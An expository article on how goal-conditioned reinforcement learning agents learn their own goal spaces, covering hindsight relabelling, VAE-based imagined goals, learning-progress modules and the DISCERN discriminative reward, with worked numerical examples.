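# How reinforcement learning agents learn their own goal spaces, and whether people can read and steer them

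## What a goal is, and what an agent must learn to have its own

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In the standard form, the agent learns a single task, and an engineer writes the reward for it. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one agent learns to reach many goals on command, such as going to different corners of a maze or putting a block wherever it is told to. Someone still has to decide what can count as a goal, how the agent recognises success and which goals it practises. Since about 2018, researchers have increasingly tried to let the agent make these decisions, so that it builds its own collection of goals from experience. Such an agent can explore a place for which nobody has written a list of tasks. But its goals are vectors of numbers that no person chose,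 and it is unclear whether people can read or change them.

### A robot arm and two balls

Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, simulated a scene that contains most of the difficulties of the subject. The scene has two balls and a robot arm with seven joints. The arm can grasp one ball and move it. The other ball moves in a random walk, and the arm cannot grasp or push it. The agent sees the scene as a 64 by 64 pixel image and is not told that the image contains balls or which one it can move.

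The basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits this scene easily. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: the angles of the joints and the positions of the balls. (A camera image is only a view of the state, but many papers treat the image as if it were the state itself.) An *action* is a motor command. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action, and the agent's task is to maximise the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

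r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.98, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 36% as much as the same reward now. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *value function* V(s) estimates the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) estimates the same sum if the agent first takes action a in state s. These estimates let the agent compare actions without playing each one out to the end.

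In the two-ball study, the agent chose the settings for a whole movement at once and then observed the outcome, whereas most other methods choose a new action at every time step. The scene suits both approaches equally well.

### One policy for many goals

Suppose the movable ball should go to the left today and to the right tomorrow. Training a separate policy for each destination wastes most of what the agent has learned about moving balls. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, proposed an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running, and the companion paper *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* explains how it works, with a delivery robot as the typical user. The agent estimates a quantity DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from situation s to goal g if it starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. When s is already the goal, the distance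 is zero. Otherwise

DG(s, a, g) = 1 + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min DG(s′, a′, g),

where T is the probability of landing in situation s′, the sum runs over all such situations, and the minimum is over the next action a′. The agent then takes whichever action has the smallest DG. This is already a *goal-conditioned policy*: a rule for choosing actions that takes both the current state and a goal as input.

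Kaelbling also noticed that a single step can update the estimates for every goal at once, because moving from s to s′ has the same physical result whatever the agent was trying to reach. With this all-goals updating, the algorithm needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning when goals changed. But the table of estimates needs 40,000 entries for a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, and a table over camera images would be far too large to use.

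In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with one learned function, V(s, g). In their preferred design, one network turns the state into a vector, another turns the goal into a vector called a *goal embedding*, and a simple operation such as the dot product combines the two into a value. Because similar goals get similar vectors, the function can estimate values for goals outside its training set. In a four-room grid world, they trained it on goals in three rooms and obtained useful values for goals in the fourth, where the agent had encountered the states but never had them as goals. They set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from, and how they are represented", and in most of their experiments the goals were simply states.

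### A goal is a pair

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), gives the definition of a goal that best fits this literature. A goal is a pair g = (z, R), where z is the goal embedding and R is the *goal-achievement function*, which scores how well a state fulfils the goal and so supplies the reward.

A goal needs both an embedding and an achievement function. In the two-ball scene, the embedding (0.5, −0.2) is just two numbers by itself. If the achievement function returns 1 when the movable ball is within 0.1 of that point, the goal is to put the ball there. If it returns 1 when the ball is anywhere else, the goal is to keep the ball away. Colas and colleagues point out that the policy also gives the goal a meaning. The achievement function determines what counts as success, while the policy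 determines what the agent does when given the embedding z. These may not agree, since a badly trained policy given (0.5, −0.2) may put the ball somewhere else every time.

The most common achievement functions measure a distance. An encoder φ turns the current state into the same kind of vector as z, and the reward is either the negative distance, −αD(φ(s), z), or 1 when the distance falls below a threshold ε and 0 otherwise. The choice of φ and D strongly affects the reward. If the agent compares raw images pixel by pixel, for example, the drifting ball can lower the reward even when the agent has placed the movable ball perfectly.

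Other goals are conditions, which a state either meets or fails. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) adapts the computer game Craftax into a test with 512 such goals, from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe. Many states satisfy the same condition, and one state can satisfy several conditions. Craftax also generates a new world for each episode, so a particular state would make no sense as the target. A sentence such as "grow any blue object" is also a goal of this kind.

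### What the engineer usually supplies

An agent that is to have goals of its own has four things to learn besides the policy, according to Colas and colleagues:

- the goal embedding, that is, how to turn a goal into a vector;
- the *goal space*, the set of embeddings that count as valid goals;
- the *goal distribution*, the probabilities with which the agent picks goals to practise;
- the goal-achievement function.

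In a hand-designed goal space, the engineer settles all four. In Ant Maze, which Matthews and colleagues give as the archetype of existing tests, a simulated four-legged robot moves through a maze, and the goal is an x and y position for its body. The robot's full state includes many more numbers, but someone who understood the task picked out the two that matter. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) likewise used an object's target position as the goal when training a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box.

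| To be settled | Maze coordinates | Block positions, in the pushing task of Andrychowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal embedding | x and y of the body | x, y and z of the box |
| Goal space | the open floor of the maze | a 30 × 30 cm square of table |
| Goal distribution | typically uniform | uniform over the square, leaving out goals already met at the start |
| Achievement function | body close enough to the target | box within a fixed tolerance of the target |

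The agent has only the policy left to learn, but the engineer's choices can determine whether it learns at all. In the picking-up task, the target was at first always in the air, and Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train a successful policy without starting half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that they could drop this trick by changing the goal distribution so that the target was sometimes on the table, without changing the arm, the reward rule or the learning algorithm.

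The obvious hand-designed goal space for the two-ball scene has four numbers, the coordinates of both balls. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues compared learned goal spaces against it and expected none to do better. Two of the four numbers, though, describe the drifting ball, which the arm cannot affect. The position of the movable ball is a *controllable feature*, an aspect of the environment that the agent's own actions can change. An agent that starts from pixels has to learn that the scene contains balls with positions, and then learn which of those positions it can change.

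### Agents that set their own goals

Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end". An agent that draws random points from an engineer's list of coordinates qualifies, even though it controls only the goal distribution. More complete autotelic agents also learn the embedding, the goal space and the achievement function, but the survey found only a few systems that tackled all four. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), a paper on how goals shape the way an agent represents its experience, still describes building agents that can represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals as "a major open challenge in AI".

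The training loop of such an agent runs roughly as follows. The agent observes the starting state, draws a goal embedding from its goal distribution, acts on it for one episode and stores what happened. It then takes a batch of stored steps, computes the rewards with its own achievement function and improves the policy. Finally, it updates the embedding, the achievement function and the goal distribution. These updates make training delicate because they change the agent's standard of success while it practises. The same vector may stand for one arrangement of the balls early in training and another later. For images, the embedding often comes from a generative model such as a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them.

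An agent like this is also hard to test, because nobody has specified beforehand what it should be able to do. Colas and colleagues therefore list indirect measures: how many different states the agent visits, how well it does on goals that the experimenter picked and held back from training, how fast it learns a later task, and what its embeddings look like. They would eventually like people to set goals for the trained agent and see what it can do. To do that, people must be able to express a goal in a form the agent can take as input.

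### Learning from a failed attempt

Early in training, nearly every attempt fails, and an agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step short of the goal learns almost nothing from these failures. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this with *hindsight relabelling*. Suppose the goal was to bring the movable ball to (0.5, 0.5), but the arm dropped it at (0.2, −0.3). The same movements would have succeeded if the goal had been (0.2, −0.3), so the agent stores the trajectory a second time with that as the goal and the rewards recalculated. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not the physics. The learning algorithm must, however, be able to use data from actions that its current policy would not have chosen.

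Relabelling has a large effect. In a toy problem, the agent sees a row of n bits and flips one bit per step to match a target row. The standard algorithm could solve this with up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling let it solve the problem with 50. On the robot arm, the algorithm solved none of the three tasks without relabelling, but with it succeeded in nearly every attempt at all three. The best variant used a handful of states from later in the same episode as substitute goals.

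Relabelling with one or a few goals became the norm because updating every goal, as Kaelbling proposed, took too much computation. Matthews and colleagues recently revived Kaelbling's idea with a network that outputs values for all 512 Craftax goals at once. Their method ran 264 times faster than relabelling each step separately with every goal, and only 34% slower than learning about a single goal.

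Hindsight relabelling needs a way to tell which goal a state has achieved. If goals are block positions, the agent looks up where the block is. If goals are points in a learned embedding, it can encode the final image and use the result as the goal. But if the drifting ball happens to reach the left edge during an episode, relabelling with the embedding records a successful attempt at "drifting ball at the left edge", even though the arm did nothing to move it there.

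### Fixed data and layered policies

Everything so far has assumed *online* training, in which the agent acts, collects data and learns from it. In *offline* training it learns only from a fixed dataset. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual aim as reaching arbitrary goal states in the fewest steps, with a reward of −1 on every step until the goal. Offline methods commonly build their training examples by hindsight relabelling, which treats a later state in a stored trajectory as the goal for the steps before it. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) notes the difficulty of distribution shift, in which the policy may come to favour actions that the dataset hardly covers. The agent cannot try these actions during training to discover that they fail. It can also only choose goals to practise from outcomes already in the dataset,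 so questions about exploration belong mainly to online training.

Long tasks often call for two policies. The higher-level policy sets a *subgoal*, or intermediate goal, and the lower-level policy tries to reach it. To get the movable ball to the left edge, the higher level might first set "gripper at the ball" as the subgoal, then "ball at the edge". *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, a 1992 paper, set out the rule that the lower level is rewarded whenever it reaches the subgoal, and only then, whether or not the overall task succeeds. This lets the lower level learn to reach subgoals while the higher level is still choosing poor ones.

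Kaelbling tried an early version on a grid with fixed landmarks as subgoals. The agent aimed for a neighbouring landmark until it entered a new region, then for the next one. This method learned faster at first than the flat algorithm and ran more than three times as fast, but its final performance was somewhat lower, partly because the landmarks forced the agent into detours. In current systems the subgoal is often a learned embedding, and the two levels communicate through it.

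### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory recur in methods for learning goals. *Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

in bits. Divide the area that the arm can reach into four quarters, and let the agent pick one of them as the destination of the movable ball. If it picks each quarter 25% of the time, the entropy of its goal distribution is 2 bits. If it picks one quarter 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the entropy drops to 1.36 bits, and if it always picks the same quarter it is zero. Skew-Fit, a method by Pong and colleagues (2019), tries to raise the entropy of the goals that the agent practises.

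*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a goal G and the final state S it is the uncertainty about the goal before seeing the final state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(G; S) = H(G) − H(G | S).

Suppose the goal is "left" or "right" with equal probability, so H(G) is 1 bit. If the movable ball ends up on the commanded side 90% of the time, someone who sees only its final position can guess the goal with 90% accuracy. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The drifting ball ends up on either side half the time whatever the command, so the mutual information is zero. This difference makes mutual information attractive for training agents to find out what they can control, and DISCERN, a method by Warde-Farley and colleagues (2018), derives its reward from it. However, an agent that always carried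 the movable ball to the side opposite the command would score the full 1 bit, because the goal could still be inferred perfectly from the final state.

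## Goal spaces learned by compressing images

The first learned goal spaces came from networks that compress images. Such a network reduces an image to a few numbers, much as an engineer's goal space describes a scene with a few coordinates, and then rebuilds the image from them. If the rebuilt image shows both balls in the right places, the numbers must contain the balls' positions in some form, so the agent can use those numbers as its goal embedding. In 2018, one group at the French institute Inria and another at the University of California, Berkeley, built agents on this idea.

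### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short vector z, the *latent code*, and the decoder turns z back into an image. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt image resembles the original. A plain autoencoder is awkward for setting goals because its codes can lie anywhere in the latent space. A vector picked at random may decode to nonsense, and the distance between two codes may not reflect how similar their images are.

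The variational autoencoder, or VAE, deals with this by adding noise and a cost. For each *latent variable*, that is, each entry of z, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's bell curves q(z|x) lie from a fixed prior p(z), normally a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every latent variable. For a single variable, the divergence is

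½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image carries no information and adds no penalty. A variable that encodes a ball's position with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training therefore favours encoding an aspect of the scene only if this improves the reconstruction by more than the added penalty.

The standard VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE uses a larger β, which penalizes information in the latent variables more heavily and pushes them to be independent of one another. Ideally, each variable then follows one aspect of the scene, such as the horizontal position of one ball. Such a code is called *disentangled*, whereas in an *entangled* code each variable mixes several aspects.

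If β is too large, the model leaves out some aspects altogether. One remedy is to set a target C for the amount of information in the code, replacing the penalty with β|KL − C|, and to raise C slowly during training. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a critical study of these methods, summarises the reasoning: a network with little capacity specialises in whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, so raising C gradually lets it learn one factor at a time. An experiment with images of simple shapes in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) is consistent with this explanation. When C was below 5 nats, the model used all its capacity to encode horizontal and vertical position, in equal parts. It began to encode the shapes' other properties at different points as C grew.

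To set itself a goal, the agent draws a vector z_g from the prior. Because the KL term keeps the codes of real images close to the prior, such a draw usually decodes to a plausible scene. The agent then acts, encodes the image it ends up with as e(x), usually the vector of means, and receives the reward

−‖e(x) − z_g‖,

the negative distance between the two codes. A single network thus supplies the goal embedding, the goal space, the goal distribution and the goal-achievement function.

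### Watching first, then acting

In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated robot arm a learned goal space. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for this type of exploring agent. The arm had seven joints, and 21 numbers determined each movement. It could pick up and move one object, a ball in one version of the task and an arrow in the other.

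The agent first watched while the experimenters moved the object to random positions. It saw each position as a 70 by 70 pixel image that left out the arm. From these images, the agent learned to encode each image as up to ten numbers and estimated how common different codes were. The encoding then stayed fixed, and the agent began to act. It drew a goal from the estimated distribution, found the past movement whose outcome was closest to it, repeated that movement with some noise and stored the new outcome.

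Péré and colleagues compared this agent with one that used the object's true coordinates as its goal space, and measured how evenly each agent's outcomes covered the area the arm could reach. They tried several ways of learning the code, including a VAE, a plain autoencoder and the much older principal component analysis. With ten latent variables, agents using any of these methods did at least as well as the agent with true coordinates, and far better than one that moved at random. In one pair of example runs, the VAE agent found about 2,400 movements that shifted the ball, compared with about 1,600 for the agent with true coordinates.

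Péré and colleagues attribute the advantage a learned code can have over the true state mainly to its producing more goals that the arm cannot reach, rather than to how well it describes the scene. The images showed the object anywhere in a square, but the arm could reach only the disc inside it, which leaves out about 21% of the square. An agent that aims beyond anything it has achieved tends to repeat and vary its most extreme movements, which pushes it towards the edge of what is possible. With ten latent variables, a larger share of the goals falls outside the reachable region. The VAE did worse with only two, the true number for the ball.

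A more flexible VAE, built to handle properties such as angles, trained on the same images but led the agent to very few movements that touched the ball. The successes came in an easy setting. Only one object moved in the images, so there was little else to encode, and the experimenters had shown the agent every position that the object could take.

Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces*, tested agents on a real six-joint arm with a tennis ball. One agent started without a ready-made set of images. It made random movements for 2,000 episodes, trained a VAE on the images it collected, and only then started to choose goals. From then on, it discovered new ball positions visibly faster. Another agent, whose VAE had trained on ready-made images, explored at least as well as one with a hand-designed goal space. The hand-designed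 space was sometimes inaccurate because the program that located the ball could give a wrong position when the arm hid it.

### Practising imagined goals

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) introduced RIG in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, which extended the approach to policies that choose a new action at every step from a camera image.

1. A random policy collects images (10,000 for most of the simulated tasks), and a β-VAE trains on them.
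2. The agent fits a Gaussian to the codes of these images, since in practice they never match the prior exactly, and draws an imagined goal z_g from it.
3. The policy receives the code of the current image together with z_g and acts for one episode. The reward at each step is the negative distance between the two codes.
4. For training, the agent relabels its stored steps. Half of the goals are new draws from the Gaussian, and half are codes of images from later in the same episode.
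5. From time to time, the β-VAE trains further on the images that the improving policy has collected.

After training, a person can set a goal by supplying a picture of the desired arrangement, which the encoder turns into z_g.

The relabelling extends the method of Andrychowicz and colleagues, which used only goals that the agent had reached in the episode. In the latent space, a goal is a vector and the reward is a distance, so the agent can pair any stored step with any goal and compute what the reward would have been. On a simulated pushing task, the half-and-half mixture did much better than either source of goals alone.

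Nair and colleagues also compared different rewards on that task. Rewarding the agent according to distance in the latent space led to faster learning than using pixel-by-pixel error. It also worked better than a reward based on the probability that the encoder assigns to the goal, although that reward has a neater theoretical justification. They suspect that the probability-based reward sometimes becomes enormous because the encoder's standard deviations are very small.

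On a real robot arm, RIG learned to reach positions from camera images alone after about an hour of practice. Learning to push a puck took about 25,000 steps. Over 15 test attempts, the puck ended up an average of 4.5 cm from its target, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight relabelling with a pixel-based reward. Nair and colleagues measured these distances by hand because the agent had no access to the puck's position. It could only observe distance in its latent space, which is not quite the same as the puck's distance from the target.

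In simulation, a policy trained only with two pucks also worked in scenes with one puck or none, without any change to the goal space. A fixed list of coordinates would have needed a convention for representing missing pucks.

### Two balls and five modules

None of these experiments contained a moving object that the agent could not affect. The two-ball scene of Laversanne-Finot and colleagues does, and it illustrates a problem with basing the reward on distance over the whole code. Suppose the code consists of only the four ball coordinates. On one attempt, the arm puts the movable ball on target, but the drifting ball is 0.8 away from its place in the goal, so the reward is −0.8. On another attempt, the arm misses by 0.5 but the drifting ball happens to be in the right place, so the reward is −0.5, which is higher even though the arm did worse.

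Laversanne-Finot and colleagues therefore split the code into *modules*, each with its own goals and its own distance. They trained a VAE with ten latent variables on images in which both balls took random positions. Then they ranked the variables by average KL divergence, which measures how much information each one carries, and grouped neighbours in the ranking into five pairs. The two coordinates of a ball matter about equally for the reconstruction, so they usually end up next to each other. The grouping relies on knowing that an object has two coordinates, and the researchers acknowledge that it is often unknown how many variables belong together.

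They compared two versions of the encoder. The disentangled version was a β-VAE with β = 150, whose information capacity they raised from 0 to 12 nats over 400,000 training steps. Split evenly over four coordinates, 12 nats is enough to distinguish about 20 positions along each. The entangled version was an ordinary VAE, with β = 1. When the researchers changed one variable of the β-VAE at a time and decoded the result, two variables moved the movable ball, two moved the drifting ball and the other six had no effect. They attribute this separation to the balls' different sizes: mistakes about the larger ball add more to the reconstruction error, so the model encodes that ball first and the smaller one once there is enough capacity. In the ordinary VAE, no variable followed a single coordinate.

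The agent does not know which module belongs to which ball. It finds out by measuring its *learning progress*. After each attempt at a goal τ in some module, it computes

δ = d(τ, o′) − d(τ, o),

where d is the distance within the module, o is the outcome just achieved, and o′ is the outcome of the earlier attempt whose goal was most similar to τ. If the agent missed a similar goal by 0.5 before and misses by 0.2 now, its progress is 0.3. A running average over roughly the last thousand attempts gives the module's interest Υ. The agent then picks module i with probability

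p(i) = 0.9 · Υᵢ / ΣΥ + 0.1 / N,

where the sum runs over all N modules. The first part gives 90% of the weight to learning progress, and the second spreads the remaining 10% evenly. With five modules, each one keeps a chance of at least 2%, and a module with all the interest gets 92%. For the drifting ball, lucky and unlucky attempts cancel out over time, so its module attracts little practice.

Each version ran 20 times for 10,000 episodes. Exploration was measured as the share of cells in a 30 by 30 grid that the movable ball reached. The maximum was about 80%, because the arm cannot reach the corners. Every agent with goals explored much more than random movements did, and the disentangled code always did better than the entangled one. With modules, the disentangled code matched the engineered coordinates. Adding modules to the entangled code reduced exploration.

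The interest curves help explain this. With the disentangled code, only the module for the movable ball kept high interest. With the entangled code, every module encoded some information about each ball, and interest in all five fluctuated randomly. The drifting ball also caused the agent to store false successes in its memory.

Modules help only when there is something to ignore. When Laversanne-Finot and colleagues made the second ball nearly stationary, modules no longer helped, though disentanglement still did. Modules also did not help on the real arm with the tennis ball, where nothing moved on its own.

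Learning progress can also work without a neatly separated code. Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, placed an agent in three simulated rooms with a television that showed random photographs. The agent could switch the television on but not choose the picture. Among methods that favour unfamiliar images as goals, one chose the running television for 80% of its goals, and Skew-Fit did so for 45% or 23%, depending on its settings. GRIMGEP groups the images into clusters and mostly picks goals from those where the agent's success rate is changing a lot. A falling rate counts too, so that the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. The television's share of the goals fell to between 10% and 15%, and scores on 20 test goals rose in every comparison, with the largest rise from 0.15 to 0.48 out of 1. However, the clusters come from a ready-made object detector, which had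 already learned from human-labelled pictures what counts as an object.

### What later methods kept

Later systems kept much of RIG, especially the encoded goal image and the reward based on distance in latent space. Skew-Fit built on RIG but chose goals differently. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) used Skew-Fit to collect the images, kept RIG's β-VAE and reward, and added language instructions.

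Sampling goals from the prior drew the most criticism. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that this assumes the agent can reach every state in the dataset at any time. If the current scene contains a blue block, the agent wastes an episode pursuing an imagined goal with a red one. The paper therefore makes imagined goals depend on the current scene.

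*Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2025) also builds on RIG and addresses another version of the problem, in which imagined goals show objects floating in the air or overlapping with solid surfaces. The method splits the code into physics and appearance variables, and favours imagined goals that look physically possible and reachable from the current state. On a simulated pushing task, the final distance to the goal was about 0.04, compared with 0.11 for RIG. But someone has to write the physical constraints for each task, which brings back part of the hand design that learned goal spaces had removed.

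A more radical change is to make the code discrete. *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called DGRL. The encoder produces an ordinary vector, which DGRL cuts into G segments of equal length. It replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of L vectors, then rejoins the segments. The result is a *discrete factorial code*, in which each segment is a factor with L possible values. With 16 factors, even a codebook of ten entries allows 10¹⁶ combinations, so an unfamiliar goal can be a new combination of familiar parts. When the agent supplies its own reward, the reward is the share of factors that match between the current state and the goal. If 12 of the 16 match, the reward is 0.75.

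Islam and colleagues used an autoencoder only in simpler environments. For harder ones they chose an encoder that learns which states occur close together in a trajectory. This variant keeps the compact code but doesn't need to reconstruct the image. In a maze, agents trained on 8 or 16 goals were better at reaching four new goals with discrete codes than with continuous ones. Performance depends heavily on the number of factors. On a hard exploration task, an existing method scored 0.93 alone, 0.96 with 16 factors and 0.70 with eight. The gain with 16 factors is smaller than the existing method's variation between runs, but the loss with eight is considerable. On a robot pushing task, using eight or 16 factors helped, but using four failed.

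The factors sometimes correspond to something recognisable. With two factors and images of coloured digits, one factor mostly captured shape and the other colour. Islam and colleagues leave open how far this holds in their control tasks. In general, a latent variable or factor need not mean anything to a person.

### A background that fills the image

Methods that reconstruct images train the encoder to capture whatever changes the most pixels, so the encoder may miss something very small that the agent can control. This weakness hardly shows in the two-ball scene.

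Suppose a 64 by 64 image shows a moving crowd, and the controllable object is a block of 3 by 3 pixels. If the decoder puts the block in the wrong place, at most 18 of the 4,096 pixels are wrong: nine where the block should be and nine where it should not. If one extra nat of information about the crowd improves the log-probability of 4,000 pixels by 0.01 each, the gain is 40. A nat about the block might improve 18 pixels by 1 each, a gain of only 18, so the crowd is encoded first. The drifting ball had only two coordinates, and once the code contained them, there was capacity left for the other ball. A crowd always has more detail to encode, so the block may never be encoded.

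If the encoder keeps the crowd and drops the block, the goal space consists of arrangements of the crowd, and the agent gets no reward for moving the block. Learning progress would not help, because it can pick out the module for the movable ball only when the code has one, and here every module would show the same lack of progress. A discrete codebook comes after the encoder, so it cannot restore what the encoder has dropped. A larger budget might help, but it would also add latent variables that describe the crowd.

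*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) reports an experiment close to this case, although its agents did not choose their own goals. A very small agent had to navigate around obstacles in front of photographic backgrounds. In the β-VAE's code, the background largely determined which states lay close together, and methods based on reconstruction performed badly. An encoder that learns from the effects of actions still captured the agent's location and the obstacles around it. Using actions was not enough by itself, because the backgrounds also disrupted a second encoder, which learns by predicting the agent's actions several steps apart.

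World models can fail when there are distractors even if they don't reconstruct pixels. *CF-JEPA* (2026) studies world models that predict future latent codes instead of future images. One such model, LeWM, failed even with the fewest moving distractors tested, although they never covered the task. *CF-JEPA* splits the code into a controllable part and an uncontrollable part, where the distractors can be encoded, and control improved. Warde-Farley and colleagues had already moved away from reconstruction in 2018 with DISCERN, which rewards the agent for outcomes that reveal the goal it was pursuing. They compared DISCERN with an autoencoder.

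## Goals defined by what the agent can control

*Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele et al., 2018) introduced DISCERN (Discriminative Embedding Reward Networks), an agent that learns its goal-achievement function without reconstructing images. The agent receives an image as its goal and acts for a fixed number of steps. A classifier then uses the final image to pick out the goal from a small set of images. The agent's reward depends on how closely the final image matches the goal in the features the classifier uses. In the two-ball scene, the position of the movable ball can help the classifier, because the agent can put that ball where the goal image shows it. The drifting ball's position doesn't help, because it is unrelated to the goal the agent was pursuing.

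### From mutual information to a reward

DISCERN starts from the mutual information between the goal image s_g and the state s_T that the agent reaches after T steps:

I(s_g; s_T) = H(s_g) + E[log p(s_g | s_T)].

Here p(s_g | s_T) is the probability that s_g was the goal, given the final state, and E is the average over episodes. This probability depends on everything the policy might do, so there is no practical way to calculate it. The usual solution is to train a classifier q that estimates it. For any q,

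E[log p(s_g | s_T)] = E[log q(s_g | s_T)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

The KL divergence is never negative, so leaving it out gives a *variational lower bound*:

I(s_g; s_T) ≥ H(s_g) + E[log q(s_g | s_T)].

A better classifier brings the bound closer to the true mutual information. For example, if an agent moves the ball to the commanded side, left or right, 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the classifier assigns 90% probability to the side where the ball ended up, the bound is also 0.53 bits. If it assigns only 70%, the bound drops to 0.36 bits.

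For a given goal distribution, neither the policy nor the classifier can change the entropy H(s_g). Warde-Farley and colleagues therefore drop this term (Skew-Fit later restored it) and maximise only E[log q(s_g | s_T)]. The policy can increase this expectation by ending in states that make the goal easy to identify, and the classifier can do so by identifying goals more accurately. They describe this as a cooperative game in which the policy is an *imitator* that communicates the goal through its actions and the classifier is a *teacher* that guesses the goal from the final state.

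### The line-up and the reward

The goals come from a buffer of 1,024 images that the agent has observed. At each step, the current image has a one in a thousand chance of replacing a random entry in the buffer. A second version, called *diverse*, favours images that differ pixel by pixel from the rest of the buffer, and it covered many more states early in training. In both versions, images of newly reached places gradually enter the buffer, so the available goals change as the policy improves. Because the buffer is finite, the teacher can compare stored images instead of modelling every possible image.

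For each episode, the algorithm draws K decoys from the buffer and adds them to the goal g. An embedding function e turns each image into a vector of length 1. It takes features from the image-processing layers of the policy network and passes them through one additional layer of 32 units. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The teacher turns the similarities into a probability with a softmax:

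q(g | s_T) = exp(β e(s_T)·e(g)) / [exp(β e(s_T)·e(g)) + Σ exp(β e(s_T)·e(d_k))],

where the sum runs over the decoys d_k. The inverse temperature β determines how strongly the teacher favours the best match. Warde-Farley and colleagues set it to K + 1 and used four decoys in their experiments.

Suppose there are three decoys, so β is 4. The final image has a cosine of 0.9 with the goal and cosines of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 with the decoys. Multiplying each cosine by β and taking the exponential gives 36.6, 2.2, 1.5 and 0.3, so the goal gets a probability of 36.6 / 40.6, or about 0.90. Training the embedding increases this probability by moving the final image closer to the goal and further from the decoys.

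The derivation suggests log q as the agent's reward, but DISCERN uses

r = max(0, e(s_T)·e(g)),

which is 0.9 in the example. The agent receives this reward on the last step and zero on all earlier steps. Warde-Farley and colleagues found that it worked better than log q because it always lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the decoys. If the first decoy had happened to be nearly a copy of the goal, with a cosine of 0.9 instead of 0.2, the probability would have dropped to 0.49 even though the agent had done just as well. The clipped cosine would still be 0.9.

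A reward based only on mutual information would fully reward an agent that always moved the movable ball to the side opposite the one shown in the goal. DISCERN avoids this by using the same function to embed goals and final images, so two identical images always have a cosine similarity of 1. If the goal shows the ball on the left and the agent puts it on the right, a decoy with the ball on the right will match the final image at least as well as the goal does, so the teacher cannot learn to treat opposite positions as a match.

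Finally, DISCERN uses hindsight relabelling. In a quarter of the training examples, it replaces the goal with one of the last three images of the episode and sets the reward to 1. These examples train both the policy and the embedding, and encourage the embedding to treat images from neighbouring moments as similar.

### Why the drifting ball drops out

If the final image shows the drifting ball at the left edge, a candidate image that also shows it there is no more likely to be the goal, because the goal and the decoys all came from the same buffer. An embedding that gave weight to the drifting ball would raise a decoy's similarity to the final image as often as the goal's, and the teacher would make more mistakes. Training therefore reduces the weight of the drifting ball, while the movable ball keeps its weight as long as the policy moves it according to the goal.

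This argument does not depend on how many pixels a feature covers. The embedding leaves out a crowd that fills the background for the same reason it leaves out a small ball, whereas an autoencoder would encode the crowd first. But the embedding can only use what the policy network's image features contain, so it will miss a small controllable block if those features omit it.

Hindsight relabelling somewhat counteracts this effect. When the substitute goal comes from the last three images of the same episode, the drifting ball has barely moved between that image and the final one, so its position helps the teacher distinguish the substitute from the decoys. A quarter of the examples therefore favour encoding the drifting ball, and whether the embedding does so depends on the balance between these examples and the rest.

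*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), the source of DISCERN's lower bound, had already shown that an agent trained on mutual information can disregard what it does not control. In one experiment, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either by one. After every action, the environment picked a random handwritten example of each digit. There were 3.6 billion possible images but only 100 controllable states, one for each pair of digits. The agent's mutual information reached 4.6 nats, enough to distinguish 99.5 states. It had learned to tell the digits apart without labels.

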